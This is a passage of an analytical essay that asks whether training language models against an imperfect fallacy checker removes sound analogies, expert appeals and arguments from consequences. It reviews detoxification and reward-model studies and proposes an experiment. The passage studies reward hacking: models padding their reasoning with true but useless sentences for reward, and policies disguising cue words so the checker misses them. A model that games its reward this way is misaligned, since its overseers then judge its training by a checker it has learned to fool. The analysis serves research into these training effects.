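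Singh also tested two general-purpose models from Meta's Llama family, using the prompts described earlier. Given the short instruction to classify an argument as sound or flawed, the larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged 18.7% of the valid arguments. When asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy, it flagged 74%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B flagged 9.3% with the first prompt and 54% with the second. Singh suspects that the models tend to be cautious and flag assertive reasoning unless told otherwise. Asking whether an argument has a fallacy may also be leading, since people seldom ask this unless they already suspect one.

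Hong and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording in older models. When they asked for a check for fallacies instead of asking whether a step of reasoning was correct, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81% to 55%, close to guessing. GPT-4 lost only about one percentage point, so a stronger model may be less affected by clumsy wording. But size alone is not enough, since Singh's larger Llama did worse than the smaller one with every prompt.

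There are several reasons not to lean too hard on Singh's exact figures.

- The test set is small, and Singh trained each classifier only once, although results can vary with the random starting point.
- Singh chose to use three copies of each pair after comparing versions on the same 300 arguments, which probably makes the 26.7% look a little too good.
- The Llama models date from 2024, and a developer building a checker in 2026 would have much stronger ones to choose from.
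- Two annotators who labelled 60 of the arguments disagreed on about one in eight, for a kappa of 0.77. One dispute was over "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist", which one of them took as a matter of definition and the other as a false choice that forgets agnostics. Ambiguity of this kind might explain some of the 40 false positives, but hardly a rate of 64% or 74%.

The choice of arguments matters most. Singh picked many of the valid ones because they looked like fallacies, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary Reddit comments. They may not be too high for a chatbot, though, because answers that give reasons often contain "because", "therefore" and "studies show", as the tricky examples do. Singh doesn't report how many of the improved classifier's 40 false positives were among the roughly 90 arguments with such phrases, but if all of them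 were, the rate for those arguments would be about 44%.

### How many flags are correct

Half of Singh's arguments were fallacious. A competent model probably argues badly much less often, and the rarer fallacies are, the larger the share of flagged arguments that are good.

If a model writes 1,000 arguments and 100 of them are fallacious, Singh's improved classifier would catch about 95 of the fallacious ones. It would also flag about 240 of the 900 good arguments (26.7%). About 95 of its 335 flags would therefore be correct, a precision of about 28%. On Singh's balanced test set, the same classifier had a precision of 78%.

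The last column below repeats this calculation for all nine set-ups Singh tested. The "worked examples" rows are for the prompt with four examples, one of which gets expertise backwards.

| Checker | Good arguments flagged | Fallacies caught | Precision if 10% of arguments are fallacious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CoCoLoFa only | 64.0% | 84.0% | 13% |
| Classifier, one copy of the pairs | 36.0% | 100% | 24% |
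| Classifier, three copies of the pairs | 26.7% | 95.3% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short instruction | 9.3% | 98.0% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worked examples | 20.7% | 98.7% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain question | 54.0% | 98.7% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short instruction | 18.7% | 98.7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, worked examples | 34.0% | 99.3% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, plain question | 74.0% | 100% | 13% |

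Flagging everything would give a precision of 10%, so the two checkers at 13% are barely better than that. Even the best checker would be wrong nearly half the time it flagged something.

The 10% share of fallacious arguments is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 30% of the arguments were fallacious, the improved classifier's precision would be about 60%, and if only 3% were, it would be about 10%. The calculation also assumes that Singh's rates would carry over to a model's own writing, which they may not. Still, getting nine in ten flags right is a demanding target on any reasonable assumption. At 10%, a checker that catches as many fallacies as the improved classifier would need a false positive rate of about 1.2% to meet it.

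### Analogies, experts and consequences taken separately

Singh's rates pool all the valid arguments, so they don't show whether a checker wrongly flags analogies more often than, say, generalisations. Hong and colleagues' results do set an upper limit on the problem for one model. For each of their 232 types of fallacy, they collected ten fallacious steps of reasoning and ten correct ones. Human experts made the correct steps by changing the fallacious ones as little as possible. Hong and colleagues then asked models whether each step was correct.

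The results combine mistakes on good and bad steps, but we can still calculate the maximum share of good steps that GPT-4 flagged. Weak analogy, slippery slope and appeal to consequences belong to a group of 58 fallacies on which GPT-4 was right 92.1% of the time. Half the steps in the group are correct, so even if every mistake was a false alarm, GPT-4 flagged at most about 16% of the good steps. For the group that includes appeal to authority, its accuracy was 88.8%, so the maximum is about 22%.

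These upper limits apply to whole groups, and the rate for a single type within a group could be much higher or lower. The steps were also easier to judge than real arguments, since each was a single inference with its premises and conclusion marked in brackets. The dataset's definition of appeal to authority should also exclude bare appeals to a qualified expert from the correct steps.

GPT-4 raised at least one false alarm, judging an ordinary defeasible argument incorrect. The premises are that people often see things called grebos during rainstorms and that rainstorms cause floods. The conclusion is that people can see grebos during floods. Perhaps grebos always leave before the water rises, but the conclusion is only that people *can* see them during floods, which is a modest claim and hardly a fallacy.

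Giving a model a definition of the fallacy to look for may not prevent such mistakes. When Hong and colleagues did this, most models became less accurate. Llama2-70B dropped from 81% to 55%, while GPT-4 stayed at about 88%. Blodgett and colleagues' step-by-step tests did improve the performance of the models they tried, GPT-4o and o1. But the task was hard, with 25 possible labels for each clause. The best model had an F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fallacies caught, of only 0.08, against 0.59 to 0.73 for humans. A score that low means the model missed most of the fallacies, mislabelled most of what it flagged, or both.

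Walton's critical questions offer a more direct way to define the good arguments. *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026) describes an earlier dataset by Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence that uses them. Its sentences follow Walton's patterns, and a sentence counts as a fallacy only when the critical questions for its pattern have no satisfactory answer, so the same form of argument can be labelled a fallacy in one sentence and not in another. Papadopulos and colleagues object that Walton's patterns cover only some of the usual fallacies and don't match them one to one. This limits anyone who wants to name every fallacy, but it matters less for analogy, expert opinion and consequences, since Walton has a pattern for each.

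In their own method, a language model reads examples of each fallacy, with explanations of what is wrong with them, and extracts a few recurring patterns. Other models then use these patterns to classify new examples. On LOGIC, a dataset drawn largely from educational websites, the patterns raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini from 61.7% to 72.2%.

Patterns drawn only from bad arguments may also fit good ones. One such pattern describes an argument that assumes a claim is true because there is no evidence against it. The argument that a drug is safe because fifty studies found no side effects fits this pattern fairly well. Testing a checker on LOGIC could not reveal this problem, because the dataset contains only fallacies.

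## What does a penalty with false alarms teach a model?

One false alarm hardly changes a model, but over many thousands of updates the small changes add up to a habit. The habit depends largely on how well the model can predict the checker's verdicts.

### Where the training leads

Developers seldom let a policy pursue reward without limit. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what would happen if they did. The best policy would write the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward measured quality perfectly. To prevent this, developers charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

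average reward − β · Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π and π₀ are, as before, the probabilities under the policy and under the starting model. The sum runs over all possible answers y to a question. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β is the price of drifting.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so a sliver must be worth the same wherever it sits. A sliver on answer y is worth the reward r(y) minus a drifting cost of β · [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1]. If that difference is the same for every answer, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must equal r(y)/β plus a constant. *EXACT* (2026) works through the calculus, and the result is

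π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is 0.1, an answer that earns 0.1 more than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7, and one that earns 0.3 more gains by a factor of about 20. If the checker's verdict on a text is partly random, the expected reward takes the place of r(y).

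The formula gives the ideal end point. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the algorithms developers run only approximate this objective, so a real training run may stop short of the end point or miss it.

### An example with analogies

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers to questions like Ana's about her boiler. It argues from an analogy in 400 of them and in some other way in the other 600. All the arguments are good, so every flag is a false alarm. The checker flags 30% of the analogies and 5% of the other answers. The 30% is close to the rate at which Singh's improved classifier flagged good arguments in general. The penalty for each flag is 1, and β is 0.1.

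If the policy can't tell which analogies the checker will flag, all it can adjust is how often it uses one. An analogy then costs it 0.3 on average, and any other argument 0.05. The formula applies to the two groups just as it does to single answers:

analogies: 0.4 × exp(−0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.020

other answers: 0.6 × exp(−0.05/0.1) ≈ 0.364

The share of analogies therefore falls from 40% to about 5% (0.020 out of 0.384). This is a fairly pure case of avoidance, because the policy almost stopped producing analogies even though 70% of them passed the checker.

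The penalty's effect on a useful analogy depends on how much extra reward the analogy gets for being useful. If it gets 0.1 more than another argument because it makes the answer clearer, its share still falls from 40% to about 13%. Without the penalty, the same bonus would have raised its share to about 64%. To stay at 40%, an analogy would need a bonus of 0.25, which is the penalty multiplied by the gap between the two flag rates. With a bonus of 0.5, its share would rise to about 89% despite the penalty. So the worst losses come when an analogy is modestly better than the other argument, or when it is much better but the reward doesn't reflect this.

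The gap between the flag rates matters more than the rates themselves. If a checker wrongly flagged 30% of everything, analogies would stay at 40% because the model would gain nothing by avoiding them. Singh's pooled false positive rates don't show this gap, so they can't show whether a model would learn to avoid one kind of argument.

Now suppose that an answer's text determines the checker's verdict, and that the policy has fully learned which answers get flagged. It can then keep the 280 analogies that the checker accepts and drop the 120 that it flags. A penalty of 1 divides a flagged answer's weight by exp(10), or about 22,000, so almost no flagged answers remain. That leaves 280 analogies among 850 answers, or about 33%. A developer would get the same result by discarding every flagged answer and asking again.

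The 120 analogies lost in the drop from 40% to 33% were as good as the rest, but a developer could easily mistake the drop for selective use. The policy has become selective by the checker's standards, which match the developer's only to the extent that the checker is right.

The two cases also respond differently to the strength of the penalty. Only the ratio of the penalty to β matters, so halving β has the same effect as doubling the penalty:

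| β (penalty of 1) | Share of analogies if the policy can't predict the flags | Share if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.4% | 33% |

Whether the policy can predict the flags matters little when the penalty is weak but a lot when it is strong. As the penalty grows, the share in the right-hand column never falls below about 33%, while the other share goes to zero.

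A developer can also arrive at a strong penalty by accident. Some train in rounds and treat the result of each round as the new starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that, in the ideal case, k such rounds have the same end point as one round with β divided by k. Two rounds at 0.1 would therefore take analogies from 40% to 5% and then to 0.4%. (In that paper's experiments, training in rounds gave better results by the true measure of quality than lowering β did, so the two are not equivalent in every way.)

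### Why real checkers fall in between

A fine-tuned classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so a policy could in principle learn to predict its scores perfectly. A prompted model may give different verdicts on the same argument from one run to the next, and no policy can learn to predict that variation.

Even a perfectly consistent checker is hard to learn completely. The policy gets verdicts only on the answers it writes, and it has to generalise from those to new questions. Korbak and colleagues add that the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. A policy also probably learns coarse lessons first, since it takes fewer examples to learn that analogies tend to lose reward than to find the exact boundary of what the checker accepts.

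Partial knowledge of that kind can nearly eliminate one sort of analogy while leaving another mostly intact. Suppose half the chatbot's analogies compare machines and half compare people, and the checker flags 10% of the machine analogies and 50% of the people analogies, so the average is still 30%. If the policy can tell the two sorts apart but can't predict which analogies within each sort will be flagged, analogies fall to about 17% of answers, and almost all of those compare machines. Analogies between people fall from 20% of answers to 0.3%, although the checker accepted half of them.

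A checker can catch every bad analogy and still train the policy away from good ones. Suppose we add any number of bad analogies to the original example, and the checker flags them all. The bad ones disappear, but under the formula the odds of a good analogy against another good argument still fall by a factor of about 12, because they depend only on how often the checker flags those two kinds of argument. The good analogies are safe only if the policy can tell which ones the checker will accept, or if the checker seldom flags them.

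A model can still learn to use a form of argument selectively, but only if the checker raises few false alarms on that form, or if the false alarms follow a pattern that the model can learn and avoid without giving up anything of value.

### When the flags follow the wording

Cue words seem at first to be a pattern of that kind. Singh's first classifier flagged the sound argument about exercise, apparently because it contained the words "studies" and "therefore". A policy can learn to avoid two words much more easily than it can learn to judge evidence.

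Suppose 300 of the 400 analogies mark the comparison with phrases like "just as" and "in the same way", while the other 100 put the two cases side by side and leave the comparison to the reader. The checker flags 40% of the explicit analogies and none of the implicit ones, so it again flags 30% overall. If the policy can control its wording but can't predict which explicit analogies will lose reward, the explicit ones fall from 30% of answers to about 1%, and the implicit ones rise from 10% to about 21%. Analogies as a whole roughly halve, and about 95% of those that remain are implicit.

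This kind of training favors disguise. The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer, so the policy moves most readily to answers that the starting model already gave fairly often, such as a sentence without "therefore". Dropping a few words usually doesn't reduce the reward for usefulness either, at least if that reward doesn't measure how easily a reader can check the argument.

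How much a reader loses when a word is dropped depends on the word. The argument about exercise is just as easy to follow without "therefore", but without "studies" the reader can't see its evidence. This is also a problem for anyone who examines the trained model, because a claim based on an unmentioned source may look exactly like a claim with no support.

More generally, training can hide what it penalises instead of removing it. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that alignment training can obscure racial biases, which then persist covertly.

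### What happened with toxicity filters

The best evidence on how an imperfect detector changes a model comes from work on toxic language, much of it from 2021, when language models were far smaller. Toxicity classifiers were known to tend to give high scores to harmless text that was in African-American English or mentioned minorities. If a detector's false alarms affect the models that developers build with it, those models should have become worse at handling this kind of text.

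Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic:

- They trained it further on non-toxic comments.
- They used a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal state as it wrote (a method called PPLM).
- They combined its word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model (GeDi).
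- They had it write ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

To see what else had changed, the researchers measured the models' perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The tweets in African-American English came with versions in what they call White-Aligned English, so the two sets had much the same content.

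With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the harmless White-Aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With GeDi's detoxification strength set to zero, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the White-Aligned versions. At high strength, it was almost 400 times as high.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare short continuations by the detoxified models with those of the original. The detoxified models did worse when the opening was in African-American English, especially at staying on topic. The researchers attribute this to correlations in the training labels. Annotators who didn't know the dialect misjudged it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those minorities are unusually common in toxic text. Singh's "studies" and "therefore"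 may have become associated with fallacies in a similar way.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained it again from scratch on filtered versions of the collection that left out pages with high toxicity scores. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages.

The model with the strictest filter became less toxic, which human raters confirmed, but it also became worse at predicting text, especially text about or by some groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on those about women. Filtering worsened predictions of text about Hispanic Americans more than text about any other ethnic group, although the unfiltered model had predicted it best. Predictions also worsened more for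 tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-Aligned English.

Few of these losses would have shown up in an ordinary quality check. Raters found the filtered models' writing about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as before, with differences of at most 4%. Welbl and colleagues also prove that when a developer filters a model's outputs, even a classifier that rejected every mention of a female actor could raise the average loss per word by only a small, bounded amount. Someone who tested a fallacy penalty by checking fluency and average loss could similarly fail to notice that the model had stopped using analogies.

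Another of their findings fits the calculations about precision. Strong detoxification removed most of the real toxicity, so the texts that the classifier still scored as very toxic were mostly false alarms, which human raters judged not toxic at all. Among the outputs of the strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The same could happen with a fallacy penalty. If training made fallacious arguments rarer, a smaller share of the flags would be correct, unless false alarms became rarer too. Once most flags were false alarms, the penalty would mostly train the model to avoid good arguments, and a developer who kept training because the checker was still flagging arguments would make the problem worse.

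Welbl and colleagues don't regard this trade-off as inevitable, and think that less biased classifiers might avoid it.

### What later work found

Later research comes closer to the case of a fallacy penalty because it tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and supply the reward in much of its training. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They also used a set of rules to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect they call African American Language. The reward models gave the better answer the higher score about four percentage points less often in the translated versions. All 17 scored the mainstream versions of the answers higher than the translated ones, even when the prompt was in the dialect.

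If the formula holds, such a reward would push a chatbot away from the dialect. But the preference may partly reflect awkward translations, since raters in an earlier study found some of the translation method's output only moderately natural. On tweets and other texts that people had written themselves, nine of the 17 reward models favoured the dialect and six favoured the mainstream version, often only slightly.

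In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in Standard English and African-American English, each time with the same answer, and compared the scores. Most of the models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and varied by subject, with Standard English scoring higher in problems about algorithms and African-American English in problems about logic and planning. When Yang showed the models single words or fragments out of context, they gave higher scores to those found only in the African-American English texts.

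These models responded to the dialect differently in different contexts, so certain words did not always lower the reward. Yang varied the dialect of the problem and not of the answer, so the result is weak evidence about which dialect a chatbot would learn to write. It is still a reason not to predict disguise from a list of cue words. A checker might punish "studies" in an answer about health and ignore it in one about history, and a policy would then learn something more complicated than dropping the word.

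Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang trained a chatbot with these rewards. The 2021 studies changed models and measured the damage, but they did not use reward training. Given the formula and the evidence from both groups of studies, it is reasonable to infer that a biased detector would produce a biased policy, but none of the four studies tests the whole inference.

### Correct steps that add nothing

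A more recent experiment did use a checker's verdicts as rewards, and found a side effect that had little to do with false alarms. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, on questions about supplied passages. A separate model checked each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. When the final answer was correct, each sentence the passage supported earned a reward of 1, and each unsupported sentence earned −1.

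The models learned to write sentences that were correct but useless. One was asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. It repeatedly stated that Ringo Lam had directed the first film and Henri Colpi the second, and that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both birth dates in its reasoning but never compared them.

Nie and colleagues responded by adding a penalty for sentences that closely resemble an earlier one, which applied at rates of about 10% to 16%, depending on the model. Removing it lowered one model's average accuracy from 62.3% to 61.1%, not much more than the variation between runs. But a second penalty, for literal repetition, stayed in place during that test, and removing that one instead lowered accuracy by nearly eight points.

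The method worked well with both penalties. When the same model answered one set of news questions correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in its reasoning fell from 21% to about 8%. Training against a checker can therefore work. The checker did make mistakes, with a precision of about 86% when tested against human annotators, but the padding didn't depend on them. A perfect checker would also have accepted the sentences about the two directors, because they were true.

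A fallacy checker has a similar weakness. A sentence that draws no inference can't commit a fallacy, so the safest answer is one that asserts things without arguing for them. The incentives differ, though. Nie and colleagues rewarded each acceptable sentence, so padding increased the reward. A plain fallacy penalty gives no reward for an unflagged sentence, so it would be more likely to encourage a model to leave reasons out than to repeat harmless ones, unless the developer also rewarded each step that passed.

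### From dialects to forms of argument

The toxicity studies support the general worry that a model can lose harmless material that resembles what a detector was meant to catch. They also give some support to the prediction that a stronger penalty does more harm, since GeDi's gap between dialects widened steadily as the researchers increased its strength.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter removed most of the web pages before training, so the model had less chance to learn about some groups. A fallacy penalty would normally come late in training, when the model already knows how to use analogies and cite experts. The model would be more likely to lose the habit of doing so than the ability, and a user who asked for an analogy might still get a good one.

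A drop in the use of analogies also differs from a drop in the use of a dialect because some of the analogies that disappear may be bad ones. No dialect makes a text toxic, so nothing is gained when a model stops using one. A speaker can also often say the same thing in another dialect, but a different argument for descaling the boiler, such as an explanation of how limescale forms, gives Ana a different reason, which may be better or worse.

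Expert testimony is probably the form easiest to disguise. A model can delete "the pharmacist says" and leave a fluent sentence about two medicines. If the checker also flagged unsupported claims, it would penalize that sentence too and push the model towards some other kind of support.

Analogies are harder to hide, because both cases have to appear in the text for the comparison to work. A model could drop the phrases that announce an analogy, as in the example, but if the checker recognised the comparison itself, the model would be more likely to avoid analogies than disguise them.

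Arguments from consequences are the hardest to disguise, because the consequence is the reason. The teacher who opposes a retake can't leave out what would happen next and still make the argument. If a checker flagged the chain of steps, a model might shorten the teacher's warning about late reports to a remark that retakes cause problems. The shorter version is less likely to look like a slippery slope, but it leaves out the steps whose probabilities a reader would want to question.

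## Has training against a fallacy checker been shown to remove these arguments?

Training against a fallacy checker has not been shown to remove these arguments. In the closest experiment, Mouchel and colleagues trained two language models to write fewer fallacies, but they did not count analogies, expert testimony or arguments from consequences before and after. Other researchers have trained models against a classifier for inappropriate comments, and an analogy disappears in one of their published examples.

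### Training on made-up fallacies

Mouchel and colleagues used Llama-2 and Mistral, two 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters each. They first trained both to write short arguments for or against a position by imitating 1,968 examples from an existing collection. For the preference training, they added the 7,872 ChatGPT fallacies described earlier, which cover 13 types in roughly the same proportions as the LOGIC dataset.

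They tried four standard training methods, including DPO, and then their own, FIPO, which adds the term for recognising types of fallacy:

loss = preference loss + λ · classification loss

The preference loss comes from a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. For the classification loss, the researchers attached a small classifier to the model. It reads the model's internal state at the end of an argument and guesses which of the 13 fallacies the argument commits, if any. For a good argument paired with a fallacy of type k, the loss is

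−[ w₀ · log P(no fallacy | good argument) + wₖ · log P(type k | fallacy) ]

The weight wₖ is the share of type k in the training data, so mistakes about common fallacies are penalized most. The weight w₀ is the smallest of those shares, so mistaking a good argument for a fallacy is penalized no more than misclassifying the rarest fallacy. That is an odd choice if false alarms are a concern, but it suited the researchers' aim. GPT-4 judged 29% of Llama-2's arguments fallacious without the weights and 17% with them.

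GPT-4 judged 400 arguments from each model. After FIPO, the share it flagged as fallacious fell from 34.5% to 17% for Llama-2 and from 32.5% to 19.5% for Mistral. With the best of the four standard methods, the share was 26% for Llama-2 and 27.75% for Mistral.

The researchers also tested Llama-2 on 100 new topics from another debate dataset. The table gives the percentage of its arguments that GPT-4 assigned to each type, before and after FIPO.

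| Type of fallacy | Original topics, before | Original topics, after | New topics, before | New topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty generalisation | 27.5 | 7 | 17 | 18 |
| False causality | 2.5 | 3.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Appeal to emotion | 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 12 |
| False dilemma | 1 | 2.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Irrelevance | 0.5 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| All others | 2 | 1.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 34.5 | 17 | 58 | 45 |

On the original topics, the entire improvement came from a drop in faulty generalisations, while the other fallacy types together rose from 7% to 10%. Appeals to emotion and false dilemmas each rose from 4 arguments to 10, but these counts are too small to support firm conclusions.

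The improvement in faulty generalisation did not carry over to the new topics. The total still fell from 58%, mostly because irrelevant arguments disappeared, but GPT-4 flagged 45% of the trained model's arguments. With only 100 topics, part of that drop could be luck. So Llama-2 seems to have learned something about the kind of argument it was trained on, and much less about generalising carefully.

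The researchers also varied λ, the weight of the classification term, trying 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest value hardly reduced fallacies. Higher values reduced them further but made the arguments worse in GPT-4's judgment, so the researchers chose 0.3. At that setting, human judges preferred the trained Llama-2's argument in 46% of comparisons and the earlier version's in 23%, so the training seems to have improved the arguments overall. The loss of quality at higher values could mean that a strong penalty also removed good arguments, or that the extra term interfered with the model's learning to write well. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

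### Why this doesn't answer the question

FIPO's rejected texts came from ChatGPT, not a checker, so few of them can have been good arguments. GPT-4 only measured the results. Training on a classifier's scores with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered the share of arguments flagged as fallacious from 34.5% to 26% for Llama-2 and from 32.5% to 29% for Mistral. That classifier was over 95% accurate at telling the original arguments from ChatGPT's fallacies, which is easier than judging arguments chosen because they look fallacious.

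Another problem is that the list of fallacies has no category for false analogy, false authority or appeal to consequences. The closest to false authority is "fallacy of credibility", which the researchers define as attacking the speaker's character, and GPT-4 never reported it in the models' output. A good appeal to an expert could still have received another label, but the experiment did not target analogies, expert testimony or reasoning from consequences.

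The arguments were also very short, at 5 to 20 words. One of the preferred arguments reads, in full, "Urbanization increases pollution." This is loosely an argument from consequences, since it is meant to show that urbanisation is bad for the planet. But 20 words leave little room to develop an analogy, or to say who an expert is and why anyone should believe her.

A model could also lower its loss by making claims without arguing for them, if most of the training pairs are like the few that the researchers print. In those, the preferred arguments are bare claims, such as that making marijuana more available is not a bad thing, while some of the fallacies make their inference explicit. One describes a cannabis smoker who became successful and concludes, with a "therefore", that every cannabis smoker will. These few examples can't establish that most pairs follow this pattern, but it would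 be easy to check in the full dataset.

There is also some doubt about the labels. When three annotators sorted each of 200 arguments into one of the 13 types or "not a fallacy", a majority agreed on a label for only 47% of them. The researchers then asked the easier question of whether annotators agreed with GPT-4's verdict, and a majority did in 95.5% of cases. Annotators who were unsure may well have accepted GPT-4's verdict, so the higher figure doesn't show that they would have reached it themselves. The doubt affects the rows of the table more than its totals, because annotators who disagree about which fallacy an argument commits may still agree that it commits one.

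Even with perfect labels, these numbers would not measure whether Llama-2 stopped using sound arguments of these kinds. They would have been the same if it had replaced every sound analogy with an equally sound explanation.

### Rewriting inappropriate comments

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, did train a model against a classifier, though not one for fallacies. Their model rewrites heated comments from online debates. The classifier marks a comment as inappropriate if, for instance, it plays on emotions too strongly, shows no openness to other views or is hard to understand. The reward was

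α · similarity to the original + (1 − α) · appropriateness

minus the usual charge for drifting from the starting model. The similarity score compares the meaning of the two texts, and an exact copy scores 1. The researchers trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 comments, which human editors also rewrote.

| Rewrites by | Accepted by the classifier | Similarity to original | Ranked best by readers |
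|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62% | 0.62 | 3% |
| Model trained mainly for similarity | 37% | 0.81 | 0.4% |
| Model trained for both equally | 83% | 0.47 | 3% |
| Model trained mainly for appropriateness | 93% | 0.36 | 29% |
| Model trained only for appropriateness | 96% | 0.25 | 45% |
| Human editors | 77% | 0.39 | 20% |

The models kept less of the original text as the reward gave more weight to the classifier. The lost text included argument as well as abuse, though human editors also changed a lot. In a debate about abortion, one commenter compares ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape to cutting off an arm broken in a fight because it brings back memories. The starting model and all three models with some reward for similarity kept this comparison. The model trained only for appropriateness removed it and wrote about how therapy can help survivors.

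This is the clearest published case of an analogy disappearing under a penalty of this general kind. Many readers will think the analogy was bad, but the reward did not depend on whether it was sound, so a good analogy in an equally angry comment might have disappeared too. This is also a single example, and nobody counted the analogies in the 225 comments or how many survived.

In another example, a commenter compares the American president's invasion of another country to Germany's invasion of Poland, and concludes that the president and Tony Blair should stand trial. The model trained only for appropriateness still compares invasions, using the word "similarly", but leaves out the president and the demand to try him. Anyone counting comparisons would record this one as preserved, although it no longer supports the commenter's conclusion.

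Readers nevertheless preferred the rewrites that changed the most. They ranked the appropriateness-only version first in 45% of cases, more than twice as often as the human editors' version, but rated it only 2.65 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A few complained that a rewrite had reversed or weakened the commenter's position. Preference judgments, including those in the FIPO experiment, are therefore a poor test of whether an argument has been preserved.

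Two members of the group returned to the problem with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) trained it to suggest separate edits to each sentence. Half the reward was for the appropriateness of the edited comment, and half was for edits that kept the sentence's meaning, were fluent and resembled human edits.

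Training with a reward for appropriateness alone raised the share of comments that became acceptable to the classifier from 40% to 90%, but similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.33. With the full reward, similarity was 0.74, but only 42% of the comments became acceptable. So the extra conditions protected the content but removed most of the gain in acceptability.

The researchers could recover some of that gain by running the trained model on its own output repeatedly. After 11 rounds, the share of acceptable comments had risen by 24 percentage points. Each edit stayed fairly close to the sentence it changed, but the comment as a whole drifted away from what its author had written. Readers ranked the eleventh version first in 82% of cases. This suggests that when a model is trained with a fallacy penalty, checking each change separately could miss the gradual loss of an argument.

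### Counting before and after

In the propaganda study mentioned earlier, Jose and colleagues counted something like argument forms before and after training. They built a detector for persuasion techniques and used it to count five of them, including loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to fear. When asked to write propaganda, Llama 3.1 used these techniques an average of 24.1 times per article before training and 1.8 times after the most effective of three training methods.

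All the test prompts asked for propaganda, so the result doesn't show what happened to the model's ordinary writing. The detector also flags legitimate writing. It had trouble telling appeals to fear from factual reporting, so it flagged a sentence about people wondering, after an earthquake in Anchorage, when a major quake would strike the west coast. It could also flag a reporter's account of fans calling a goalkeeper "useless" as name-calling, although the reporter was only repeating what they said. If the trained model had stopped giving sensible warnings or reporting other people's words, the resulting drop in flagged passages would have been counted as progress.

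A short search found no newer experiment that trains a model against a fallacy checker, but one may exist.

### The missing experiment

An experiment that could answer the question would train several copies of one model on the same questions, with the same reward for quality. Only the penalty would differ:

1. No penalty.
2. A penalty from a strict checker, for example one that follows CoCoLoFa's definition and flags any bare appeal to a valid expert.
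3. A penalty from a checker with fewer false alarms, such as a classifier trained on contrast pairs like Singh's.
4. Random penalties, at the same rate as the strict checker's flags but regardless of what the answer contains.

The random penalties test whether any noisy penalty might disturb training. By the reasoning in the previous section, they should not change the mix of arguments. If analogies also became rarer under random penalties, something other than the checker's judgment would be responsible.

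Before training, the researchers should measure how often each checker flags good analogies, testimony, reasoning from consequences and other good arguments, since how much a model avoids each kind depends on the gaps between these rates. They should also check that the two checkers catch about the same share of real fallacies. Otherwise the third copy might keep more analogies only because its checker was more lenient about everything.

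The test prompts need the most thought. Before seeing any model's answers, specialists should choose questions that each form of argument would answer best. A pharmacist might pick questions where a patient mostly needs to know what the experts say, while a heating engineer might pick ones best answered by a comparison with a similar boiler. Only prompts that several specialists agree on should be kept. A second set should contain prompts where the form would be a mistake, such as a question that invites an appeal to a celebrity's views on homeopathy. This set would show whether the model had become more selective. Some test topics should be absent from training, because so little of FIPO's effect on generalisations carried over.

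People who don't know which copy wrote an answer would then judge three things.

- **Use:** whether the answer contains the form, and whether the form supports the answer's conclusion. The rewritten comment about invasions would pass the first test and fail the second.
- **Quality:** how good the argument is, in the opinion of specialists and not of the checker. Readers' general preferences are not enough, as the rewriting studies show.
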